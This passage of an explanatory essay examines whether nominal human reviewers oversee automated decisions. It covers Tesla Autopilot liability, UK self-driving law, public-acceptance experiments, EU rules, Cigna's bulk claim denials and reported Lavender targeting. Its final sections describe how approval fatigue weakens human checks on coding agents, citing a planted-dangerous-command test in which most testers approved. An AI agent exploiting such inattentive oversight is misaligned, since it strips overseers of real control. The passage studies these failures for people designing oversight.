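The gap in blame between McGee and Tesla was 34 points, compared with about 56 between driver and manufacturer in the experiment by Beckers and colleagues. The gap was smaller even though McGee had been more careless than most of the drivers in the experiment's stories. The comparison is rough because the scales differ. The jurors had also seen detailed evidence about what the manufacturer knew, while the participants in the experiment had not.

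The victims, Benavides Leon and Angulo, had never used Autopilot, which probably mattered too. The jurors could hold the driver mainly responsible and still award damages against Tesla. Marquette Law School notes that in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking and the jury did not blame Tesla at all.

The punitive award is the most vulnerable part of the verdict. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the award has no legal basis when the jury found the driver primarily responsible. But punitive damages depend on how badly a defendant behaved, and a company can behave recklessly even if someone else contributes more to the crash. Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom ruled that a reasonable jury could find that Tesla "acted in reckless disregard of human life" (Fortune,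 2025).

Tesla has a better argument about the amount of punitive damages. It contends that Florida caps them at three times the compensation awarded against Tesla alone, which would be about $128 million. If the cap were based on all the compensation, including McGee's share, it would be $387 million and the award would stand. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution limits the punitive award to Tesla's share of the compensation.

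In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, ruling that the trial evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. On 9 July 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other business groups filed a brief supporting Tesla. They object to a legal duty to fit safety features that are not standard in the industry, and they list the appeal as pending.

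### The British immunity for a "user-in-charge"

American drivers cannot assume that a more capable car will protect them from liability. Mercedes-Benz allows drivers to take their attention off the road in limited conditions, but Houck reports that when asked who would be responsible if its self-driving system crashed, the company answered that existing liability law would decide.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives a clearer answer for cars the government has authorised as self-driving. To qualify, a car must be able to drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it or the road in order to intervene. While the self-driving feature is on, the person in the driving seat is the "user-in-charge" and is not criminally liable for how the car drives. A company, the authorised self-driving entity, answers to the regulator, which can fine it, order changes or suspend the car's authorisation.

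The immunity would not have protected Vasquez, Riad or McGee, because their systems needed someone to watch the road. The distinction is sensible because a company that wants its customers to have the immunity has to accept that they may not be watching, so it cannot blame them afterwards for failing to watch. The Act also makes it an offence to market an unauthorised car in a way likely to make people think it can drive itself. A British prosecutor could have tested whether the name Autopilot broke that rule.

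The Act calls a takeover request a "transition demand". It must come with enough time for the user to take control safely.

| Stage | Who answers for the driving |
|---|---|
| The car is driving itself | The company |
| The car has asked the user to take over, and the time allowed is still running | The company |
| The user has taken control | The user |
| The time has run out and the user has not responded | The user, who loses the immunity |

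In the last case, the car must be able to handle the situation safely, for example by stopping, but the user still loses the legal protection. Users also remain responsible throughout for matters other than driving, such as being sober, holding a licence, having insurance and parking legally. They may stop watching the road, but they must stay ready to notice a request.

The fairness of this arrangement depends largely on how long the transition lasts. An existing UN regulation for motorway lane-keeping systems normally gives drivers at least ten seconds before the car starts to stop itself. Under a ten-second rule, the slowest driver in the unhurried Southampton experiment, who took 25.7 seconds, would have lost the immunity before touching the controls. Someone who responds within two seconds meets the deadline but becomes the driver before having much chance to understand the traffic.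 A court would compare their driving with that of a careful and competent driver in the same circumstances, which would need to include having just looked up.

The law can let injured people collect compensation before anyone settles these questions. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay the victim when a self-driving car causes an accident, and the insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The Benavides family, by contrast, had to prove a defect in court, and Tesla is still contesting the award more than seven years after the crash.

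The criminal law is less complete. The 2024 Act makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information from the regulator or provide false information, with heavier penalties if someone dies. But if a company is honest and its car still drives dangerously, the user is immune and the company mainly faces regulatory penalties. Prosecutors would have to use the general law on corporate manslaughter, which requires a gross failure in how the company organised its work.

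The government has to write detailed rules before it can authorise any cars. In June 2025 it said it aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027 and would allow small trials of driverless taxis from spring 2026. Those taxis have no user-in-charge, so on that timetable no British motorist has the immunity in 2026. A driver who trusts a partly automated car too much can still face prosecution, as Riad did.

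## Do people want a human to decide, and does a nominal one satisfy them?

The public may refuse to accept an automated system unless a human is in charge, long before a failure leads a court to decide who must answer for it. In 1983, Bainbridge wrote that automated systems would always involve people, partly because "the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human component". She gave no evidence for this. That same year, the French city of Lille opened a metro line with no drivers on its trains, and passengers rode it. Staff watched the trains from a control room, so Lille did not prove her wrong, but it suggests that the human component can be someone the public never sees.

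If so, a nominal operator might satisfy people. That depends on what they want a human for. Amsterdam's city government proposed an algorithm for finding illegal holiday rentals. Suppose it flags a woman whose brother stayed in her flat for a month. She might want four things from a human official:

- **Competence.** The official may be better than the algorithm at telling a brother from a paying guest.
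- **Reasons and a hearing.** The official can explain the suspicion and listen to her reply.
- **Mercy.** If she did rent out the flat, to pay for a funeral, the official can let her off.
- **Someone answerable.** If the city fines her wrongly, she wants a person who has to justify it.

An official who approves every case the algorithm flags gives her very little of this, but she may not know that.

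### Objections to machines deciding

In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2018) asked Americans and Canadians to rate, from 1 to 5, how acceptable it was for a human or a computer to make grave decisions. For life-and-death choices while driving, the human scored 4.33 and the computer 2.80. For parole decisions, a committee scored 3.42 and a computer 1.80.

People's objection to the computer went beyond expecting it to choose badly. In one story, either a doctor or a computer decided on a risky operation for a child facing paralysis. Even when participants read that the operation had succeeded, the doctor scored 3.43 and the computer 2.71. The objection seemed to come partly from a belief that machines cannot fully think or feel. But giving the computer an expressive voice and having it describe its emotions did not make people significantly more willing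 to let it decide.

A higher success rate could overcome the objection, but only when people compared a doctor and a computer directly. Participants had to choose one of the two for the same operation. When both had a 75% success rate, 7% chose the computer, but 72% did when its rate was 95%. Other participants read about only one decision-maker, along with the average success rate for doctors, and a higher success rate made no significant difference to them. Real patients are more like the second group, since hospitals seldom show the two records side by side.

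In another of the studies, 100 people chose whether the computer, the doctor, or the doctor with advice from the computer should make the decision. Four chose the computer alone, 32 the doctor alone, and 64 the doctor with advice, so 96 wanted a human to have the final say. They presumably imagined a doctor who would weigh the advice, and nothing in the story indicated that the doctor would always follow it. The answers also date from before chatbots were common, and people may now think better of a computer's ability to reason.

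### When people prefer the algorithm

The preference for humans is far from universal. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke et al., 2021) reviewed 39 studies, 14 of which compared the perceived fairness of human and algorithmic decisions, and found that neither was consistently seen as fairer. (The published version (2022) covers 58 studies.) In one survey, 54% of people thought an AI would make fairer decisions than a human, and 33% thought the opposite. In another, students rated university admissions by algorithm as fairer than admissions by a committee. In most studies of hiring and criminal justice, people rated human decisions as fairer, mainly because they thought algorithms ignored context.

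The type of task explains some of the disagreement. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes an American experiment in which people judged humans and algorithms about equally fair at mechanical tasks such as scheduling. Starke and colleagues add that participants in the same experiment favoured humans for tasks that seemed to need human judgement. The stakes predict people's views less reliably. Bigman and Gray's participants objected strongly to computers deciding on parole, but another study in the review found that people thought algorithms fairer than humans for high-impact decisions in health and justice.

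People's preferences also depend on which human they have in mind. In an American experiment on traffic policing, Black participants preferred red-light cameras to police officers after seeing a picture that suggested the local force had few Black officers. Discretion lets an official be prejudiced as well as merciful, so people who expect prejudice have a good reason to prefer a machine. Conversely, *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that people favour human decision-makers partly because they expect them to be easier to persuade, so some of the demand for a human is for a sympathetic one.

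### A reviewer who usually follows the machine

*Fair Governance With Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2023) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing a nominal reviewer. Each of the 1,598 participants, Americans recruited online, read about three kinds of public decision: where to send police patrols, which pupils a school should admit, and where to settle refugees. Each participant saw only one way of making these decisions and rated its fairness and accuracy from 1 to 7.

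| Who decides | Fairness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A human who sees the computer's analysis and always does their own | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| A human alone | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| A human who usually relies on the computer and only sometimes does their own analysis | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| A computer that no human can override | 4.64 | 4.83 |

Adding a human who usually followed the computer raised the fairness rating by 0.20 points, while adding one who examined every case raised it by 0.56. The mostly passive reviewer therefore raised the rating a bit more than a third as much as the fully engaged one, presumably with much less than a third of the work. The gain was statistically significant but very small, and even the computer alone was rated above the midpoint of the scale.

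Participants wanted the reviewer for more than competence. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found that people rated the computer alone lower regardless of how accurate they thought it was. By contrast, people preferred the fully engaged reviewer to an unaided human largely because they expected more accurate decisions.

The passive reviewer in this experiment had the final say and studied some of the cases, so they were not entirely nominal. In a stricter test, researchers would tell participants that the reviewer had approved all of the computer's last 10,000 recommendations. If that reviewer still scored higher than the computer alone, participants would be giving credit only for the presence of a human.

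Other experiments have found no benefit from an overseer. In *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, Martin and Waldman (2022) gave Americans scenarios in which companies used algorithms to make decisions about advertisements, music, videos, job applications and insurance claims, and asked them to rate the decisions' legitimacy from −100 to +100. In some scenarios, the company had hired a professional to oversee the automated decision. In one survey, these decisions scored about 6 points lower than those where the company had only told people that a computer made the decision. In three other surveys, the overseer made no significant difference.

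A right to appeal to a review board did better, adding about 5 points in one survey and 8 in another, again compared with notice alone. It made no significant difference in the two surveys where some decisions depended partly on the person's race or the day of the week. The result of the decision mattered more than any of these procedures. In the survey where the right to appeal added 8 points, an unfavourable result subtracted 27.

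An appeal may work better than an overseer because it gives the affected person something to do. The woman in Amsterdam can tell whether anyone answers her appeal, but not whether an overseer has opened her file. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) criticizes research on human oversight for concentrating on the operator and neglecting the person affected. Martin and Waldman's result supports that criticism. But their participants read only that an appeal was possible, not how often appeals succeeded, so a review board that rejected every appeal might have done just as well until people learned of its record.

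Yurrita and colleagues describe two earlier experiments, one of them partly their own, in which adding a human supervisor to an algorithm did not significantly change perceived fairness. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) notes that a right to contest the decision did raise perceived fairness in one study where oversight had no detectable effect. Nagtegaal found some benefit from combining a human with an algorithm in an experiment where the human weighed the algorithm's advice and then decided. That fits the pattern in the table above, where people gave the most credit to a human who visibly did some work.

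In a 2025 study, Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 21 people who let out holiday homes, then gave 223 participants a version of the Amsterdam case. Participants thought a human working with an algorithm was more able and benevolent than an algorithm alone. Those who thought the decision-maker was able and honest also tended to think the process was fair. These findings are more favourable to human involvement, but they again concern what people believed the human would contribute.

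The University of Exeter's *Human input boosts citizens' acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness* describes research on applications for government permits. Human involvement made people more willing to accept AI, but the system's cost and accuracy seemed to influence them more.

An agency that surveys only people's trust in government can also miss a drop in their sense of control. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) reports an experiment in which people read about government tasks that officials handled alone or with help from AI. Describing the AI's benefits raised their trust in government but lowered their sense of control.

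Together, these experiments suggest that a nominal reviewer increases acceptance slightly at best, and often not at all. People respond more to a good result, a reviewer who does the work, or a chance to object.

### Driverless taxis

People's reactions to hypothetical scenarios may not last once they have used the technology. Waymo sells rides in driverless taxis in several American cities, and its paid rides grew from about 250,000 a week in April 2025 to more than 400,000 by early 2026. Yet when the motoring association AAA surveyed American drivers in early 2025, 61% said they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle and 13% said they would trust one.

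These figures are compatible. Even if a different person had taken each of those 400,000 weekly rides, the passengers would have been only about one American in 850. Riders who say they feel safe also chose to get in and may have been less afraid to begin with, so their confidence is weak evidence that experience reduces fear.

Polls of a whole city avoid some of this problem. In San Francisco, where the cars have become a common sight, polls by the advocacy group GrowSF found that voter support for driverless taxis rose from 44% in 2023 to 67% in 2025. Many of those voters had presumably never taken a ride, so the increase does not depend on who chose to become a passenger. But Waymo's main rival, Cruise, stopped operating there after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, and voters may simply have liked Waymo better. A cleaner test would offer free rides to randomly chosen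 residents and later compare their views with those of residents who received no offer.

Waymo keeps staff who can remotely answer queries from its cars, so Bainbridge's remark still holds if those staff count as a human component. But it is clearly wrong if it means the public will never accept a dangerous machine without a human on board.

A taxi passenger mostly wants a competent driver, does not need the driver's mercy, and can take a different taxi. A prisoner applying for parole cannot choose a different parole system and may badly want a hearing. Demand for human drivers could therefore fade almost completely while demand for human parole boards remained just as strong.

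### The case for a right to a human decision

European data protection law already restricts some fully automated decisions. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubted that any principle supports a general right to have a human decide. He considered whether human decisions are more accurate, whether people need a human to take part and receive reasons, whether machines fail to treat people as individuals, and whether machine decisions do wider harm. He concluded that none of these concerns justifies a general right. To address unfairness, discrimination and invasions of privacy, he preferred a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that people could enforce in court.

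Huq's position is strongest when competence is the only issue. If a machine makes fewer mistakes than an official, a right to have the official decide leads to more mistakes, which may harm other people. A nominal reviewer cannot make the decisions more accurate, because they change nothing.

Defenders of the right to a human decision often appeal to dignity instead. Yurrita and colleagues cite legal scholars who argue that human involvement respects the fact that people are not fully determined. On this view, the woman in Amsterdam is entitled to a decision-maker who can recognise that she is not what her data predicts. Huq could reply that officials also judge by stereotype and habit. Whether or not the dignity argument succeeds, a nominal reviewer does not meet its standard. A reviewer who never opens her file still treats her as a data point, and arguably insults her more than the program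 does, because the reviewer could have listened.

Another defence of human decision-making rests on what governments owe the people they coerce. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that a public agency must give reasons, let people participate and allow review, however accurate its decisions are. A nominal reviewer can sign a letter of reasons, but because they did not make the decision, they can only repeat the computer's explanation or invent one. Still, these duties do not obviously require a human to make every decision. An agency could have a computer apply a simple published rule and print the reason, then employ people to hear objections.

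A nominal official comes closest to satisfying the argument from democratic accountability. Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, explains that German constitutional law generally reserves public power for officials whose appointment can be traced through the government and parliament to the voters. An official who signs whatever the computer produces completes this chain on paper, but voters can influence a decision through that official only if the official can influence it. Otherwise, voters need to reach whoever approved the algorithm, and they could hold a minister to account for that approval without anyone signing each case.

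Engel points out that traffic lights replaced police officers at junctions long ago. Few drivers dispute a red light's authority to stop them. Elected legislators decided what the light means, and a driver fined for ignoring it can go to court. The light works well as a machine with public authority because the rule is simple, everyone knows it in advance, and hardly anyone needs leniency, none of which is true of parole.

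People may also value democratic procedure less for its own sake than these arguments assume. Engel describes a laboratory experiment in which participants could give up some of their earnings for more influence over which organisation received their taxes. They paid more when they got more influence. But most of them expected other people to choose organisations that they liked too, so Engel and his colleagues concluded that they wanted influence mainly to get the result they preferred. Martin and Waldman's participants also cared more about the result than the procedure.

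A nominal reviewer gives people someone to complain about. The experiments on blame suggest that people may find this satisfying even when the reviewer could not have prevented the mistake. But the woman in Amsterdam wanted someone who could justify the fine, and a reviewer who had no real part in the decision cannot do that.

### Acceptance that depends on not knowing

Engel distinguishes between legitimacy as a fact about what people accept and legitimacy as a standard that a decision ought to meet. A nominal reviewer can win some acceptance without doing anything to help the decision meet that standard. Whether this is deceptive depends on what the organisation has led people to believe.

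Hermstrüwer and Langenbach told participants that the reviewer would usually rely on the computer, and participants still thought this arrangement slightly fairer than the computer alone. If people know how little a reviewer does and still want one, an organisation can provide one without deceiving them. But some participants may have assumed that the reviewer would pick out the difficult cases, which the description did not promise.

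An organisation that announces only that "a human makes the final decision" invites people to imagine a reviewer who examines every case. In the experiment, that reviewer scored 0.56 points higher than the computer alone, while the mostly passive one scored 0.20 points higher. If the organisation employs the passive one, nearly two-thirds of the extra acceptance depends on a false belief. This is a rough estimate, because the ratings come from separate groups, not from people who learned the truth. Acceptance might fall by more than the difference if people did learn it, since trust, as Engel notes, is much easier to destroy than to build.

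The city could avoid the deception by telling the woman what its official did. Her letter might say that an official checks one in twenty of these decisions, that nobody checked hers, and that she can ask for a check within 30 days. The city would then need enough officials to do every check people asked for.

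## Do rules that require human approval produce real review?

Lawmakers can easily require a person to approve a decision, but making that person examine it first is much harder. European legislators and judges have tried to ensure real review by defining what counts as human involvement.

### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, contains the best-known rule of this kind. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. Refusing someone a loan can have such an effect. An organisation may still fully automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or explicitly accepted by the person. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their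 side and contest the result.

The word "solely" leaves a loophole, because a bank could have an employee click "confirm" on every refusal and argue that a human took part. In their 2018 guidance, European data protection authorities said that a token gesture does not count and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view of Uber, which had removed drivers from its app for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the decisions, but the court was not convinced that their part was much more than symbolic.

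SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores for how likely people are to repay their debts. After a bank refused someone a loan, SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the bank had made the decision. But the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated, so the applicant risked getting an explanation from neither company. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

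After this ruling, a company cannot keep a score out of Article 22's scope simply by adding a loan officer at the end of the process. But the ruling does not require the bank to give that officer more power. The companies could instead try to rely on one of the article's exceptions.

The EU's AI Act deals with the reviewer more directly. Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the European Commission's published text, *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect malfunctions, interpret its output and decide to disregard it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) quotes the aim of this oversight,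 which is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them, partly because the technical standards were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives two new dates:

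- **2 December 2027:** systems for listed uses, which according to the National Law Review include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement.
- **2 August 2028:** AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Even then, making overseers aware of automation bias may not achieve much, since many of Parasuraman's participants missed failures despite a similar warning.

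### Green's case against human oversight

In 2022 Ben Green, a scholar at the University of Michigan, published a survey of 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials could overrule the algorithm, and some required human input to be meaningful. Green argued that people mostly cannot recognise and correct an algorithm's mistakes, though all the policies expected them to.

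Overruling an algorithm can also make decisions worse. The economist Alex Albright studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where the rules recommended release without cash bail for defendants a risk tool rated low or moderate risk. Judges overrode that recommendation more often for Black moderate-risk defendants than for white ones.

Green's second argument is that oversight policies make flawed algorithms acceptable. When critics object that an algorithm is inaccurate or unfair, the agency can answer that an official makes the final decision. The agency can then use a system it could not otherwise have defended, and the official gets the blame for the system's mistakes. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the economic institute ZEW, said in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people treat oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about the AI once a human is looking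 over it.

Green would replace such rules with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and provide evidence that its proposed human oversight would work. The public or its representatives would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if they approved. For example, an agency that wanted officials to check a computer's accusations of benefit fraud might have to test whether the officials could tell sound accusations from false ones before it accused any real claimants.

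The best reply to Green is that reviewers sometimes catch mistakes nobody could have foreseen. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child welfare hotline used a tool that scored the risk to each child. For a time, a software fault made it show some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova reported in 2020 that the workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong. They had other information about the families, including what callers said. A public body that had approved the tool a year earlier could not have caught those errors. Institutional oversight can also become nominal if a council has one evening to approve a long technical report it does not understand.

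Green could accept much of this reply, since his scheme keeps human reviewers where there is evidence that they help, as there is in the Allegheny study. The harder disagreement is about untested reviewers. Defenders of oversight can point to Michigan's unemployment system, where accusations were wrong much less often when a human took part. But that comparison is the right one only if the agency would have used the algorithm anyway. If the algorithm was approved because a human was promised to review it, we should compare the reviewed algorithm with no algorithm.

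### How many seconds a reviewer has

Before asking whether reviewers are diligent, one can calculate how much time they have. If *r* reviewers spend a share *u* of their time on review, and *c* cases arrive each hour, then the average number of seconds available for each case is

*t* = 3,600 × *r* × *u* / *c*.

If two reviewers share 90 cases an hour and spend 75% of their time on them, they have 60 seconds for each case. If the organisation buys software that triples the number of cases, they have 20 seconds, even though their authority and instructions haven't changed. The organisation would have to hire four more reviewers to restore the full minute.

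A rule could require human review of only some cases. How many need review depends on more than the AI system's accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, humans had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 tasks.

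### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how the US health insurer Cigna rejected claims. A system called PXDX compared the code for a patient's test or treatment with the code for the diagnosis, and flagged pairs that did not match Cigna's list. Doctors then signed the rejections, reportedly without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

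One doctor reportedly rejected about 60,000 claims in one month. If the doctor worked 160 hours that month solely on these claims, each received at most 9.6 seconds on average. Five minutes per claim would have taken 5,000 hours, or the full working time of more than 30 doctors. So even if the 1.2-second figure were wrong, the number of claims alone would rule out a serious medical review of each one.

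Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PXDX was simple sorting technology and not AI, that it sped up payment for routine and mostly inexpensive procedures, and that it did not deny anyone care because the review took place after treatment. Part of this defence is fair. If a policy does not cover a certain test for a certain diagnosis, a doctor can quickly see that the codes do not match. But the computer had already detected the mismatch, so the doctor's signature added no medical judgement. Patients who had received the care could also still be billed for it.

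Cigna's average of 1.2 seconds per claim could include careful reviews of a few unusual cases, but it is too short for doctors to have examined every claim they rejected. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that rejecting 50 claims at a time took ten seconds, or 0.2 seconds each. If doctors handled 99 of every 100 claims that way and spent 100 seconds on the remaining one, the average would be about 1.2 seconds.

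Several states have since passed laws on who may deny care:

- **California**, since January 2025, requires a physician or another qualified health professional to make any decision to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. The law covers algorithms and "other software tools" as well as AI, so an insurer cannot escape it by calling its system a sorting tool.
- **Texas**, since September 2025, bars the companies that review claims from using an automated system to make such a denial, even in part.
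- **Arizona**, since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each such denial individually, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

Cigna's doctors were already signing the rejections, so a law that only required a clinician's decision might have changed little. Arizona's wording addresses bulk signing more directly, but none of these laws sets a minimum time for a review or a maximum number of cases. Doctors could easily evade a minimum time by leaving a file open without reading it. A maximum would probably be easier to enforce, because a regulator should easily spot a doctor who signs 60,000 rejections in a month.

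### Twenty seconds for a target in Gaza

In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described an AI system called Lavender that had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. They said an officer often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising an attack, mainly to check that the target was a man. One officer said he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

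The same officers said the army had checked a sample and knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. If that rate applied to everyone it marked, it would have wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Checking that a target is male would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a civilian man.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it was lawful to attack. These accounts conflict about what the software did, but less about the review, because officers may not follow a directive. Records of which files each officer opened, and for how long, could show what happened, but the military has not published them.

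The number of targets does not fully explain the 20-second reviews. The officer who called himself a stamp said he handled dozens of targets a day, and 50 targets at 20 seconds each would take less than 17 minutes. He may have had many other duties, but his account suggests that his superiors did not expect a longer review. More time would have helped only if he had evidence that Lavender had not used.

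### Answering for the machine's decision

Some employees cannot change a decision, however long they spend on it. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers who used automated systems in healthcare, finance and management. The five finance workers had to tell customers about loan decisions that software had made. Lee and colleagues call such a worker an "explainer-of-record", because customers expect the worker to justify a decision that someone or something else made.

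One loan officer described two customers in very similar situations. The system had approved one and refused the other, and he could only apologise. Two branch managers described customers who had gone bankrupt for reasons such as medical costs or natural disasters. They thought the system had missed this context, but it gave them few ways to add the information or change the result.

Other workers could disagree with the software but had a reason not to. A recruiting director said that people had to explain themselves to the team only when they departed from the AI's recommendation. A busy person will rarely write an explanation when one click would finish the job. The doctors in the study, however, still made the final decision and evaluated the software's suggestions as a normal part of their work. Interviews with 16 people cannot establish how common either arrangement is.

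### Approving an AI agent's actions

AI agents that write software may ask for permission before running a command or changing a file, so the people using them may have to approve requests many times a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for when these repeated requests lead people to stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many users have also found ways to avoid these requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

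Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Actions can do harm that doesn't show up in the code, such as deleting data or exposing a password. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents were more likely than others to approve actions this way, so awareness of the risk did not seem to be enough to make them review carefully.

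Approval requests are often hard to judge because, as *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out, they show the command and not its effects. A request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but a user who approves it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which drew on interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey of 115, found that people considered an action's risk and scope and whether it fitted the task. These are sensible criteria, but people can apply them only if the request gives them the relevant information.

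### Why a low reversal rate is not proof

A 97% approval rate could mean that reviewers are rubber-stamping requests or that nearly all the requests were harmless. Suppose two reviewers each check 1,000 machine decisions and never reverse a correct one.

| | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions by the machine | 20 | 200 |
| Decisions the reviewer reverses | 20 | 20 |
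| Wrong decisions that remain | 0 | 180 |

Both have a reversal rate of 2%, although the first is perfect and the second misses nine errors in ten. If *e* is the machine's error rate, *h* the share of errors the reviewer catches and *f* the share of correct decisions the reviewer wrongly reverses, then

reversal rate = *eh* + (1 − *e*)*f*.

We cannot work out three unknowns from one number. A high reversal rate is no better as evidence, since the reviewer may be reversing good decisions, as some of the Kentucky judges may have done. The banks in the SCHUFA case might also have refused many low-scoring applicants because of other facts in their applications. Measuring the score's effect would require changing the score and keeping the rest of the application the same.

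A falling rate of objections is also ambiguous. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to public projects. Reviewers approved 30.1% of submissions in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second. By the end, they wrote about a fifth fewer comments per review. Approvals of human-written code fell over the same months. Yu and colleagues think reviewers were becoming less careful. But they did not measure the code's quality, and reviewers would also have commented less and approved more if the agents' code had improved.

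Researchers can test whether review is real by planting known errors, because they know what the reviewer should have caught. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to work with its agent and, once in each session, replaced a permission request with a request to run an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. This drop resembles the vigilance decrement, the decline in people's ability to detect problems during long monitoring tasks.

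Anthropic also tested an automated classifier on the same commands, and it blocked 937 (89%). The testers caught only six that the classifier missed, so requiring a human's approval as well would have raised the total blocked to 943.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic also benefits if customers let the agent work without interruptions, and it does not report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in this test. Still, these problems do not easily explain a difference as large as 89% to 14%. In August 2026 Anthropic began making the classifier the default for individual and team subscribers, replacing user approval. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

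Users seem to pay more attention when an agent asks about something larger. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of the plan rejections are probably matters of taste, but a person who rejects a plan has at least read some of it.

### Making agents' work easier to check

Better displays might help reviewers who do want to check. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested this at Microsoft Research in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent they used browses the web to complete tasks and records its steps in text and screenshots.

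In the first study, participants used the existing display. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of those, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket so it estimated one, and only three participants noticed.

The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when shown a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, although the tasks differed between the designs. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable.

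For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into a new interface and linked each item to its evidence. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the old interface for four and the new one for the other four.

| | Old display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when participants caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
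| Average confidence when they missed one (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The gain in accuracy, from 35 to 37 correct judgements out of 48, could easily be chance. The study had too few participants to rule out either a moderate benefit from the interface or some harm. The rise in misplaced confidence is also uncertain, but it has a plausible explanation. The interface put a green tick beside a requirement whenever the agent's own record indicated that the agent had met it, even if the record was wrong.

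Many participants checked answers by redoing the task. Even with the new interface, catching an error took nearly four minutes, so a reviewer who spent that long on every answer could check about 15 an hour. If an employer expects 60 an hour, the reviewer has one minute for each.

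## What does an organisation gain by keeping an operator who controls little?

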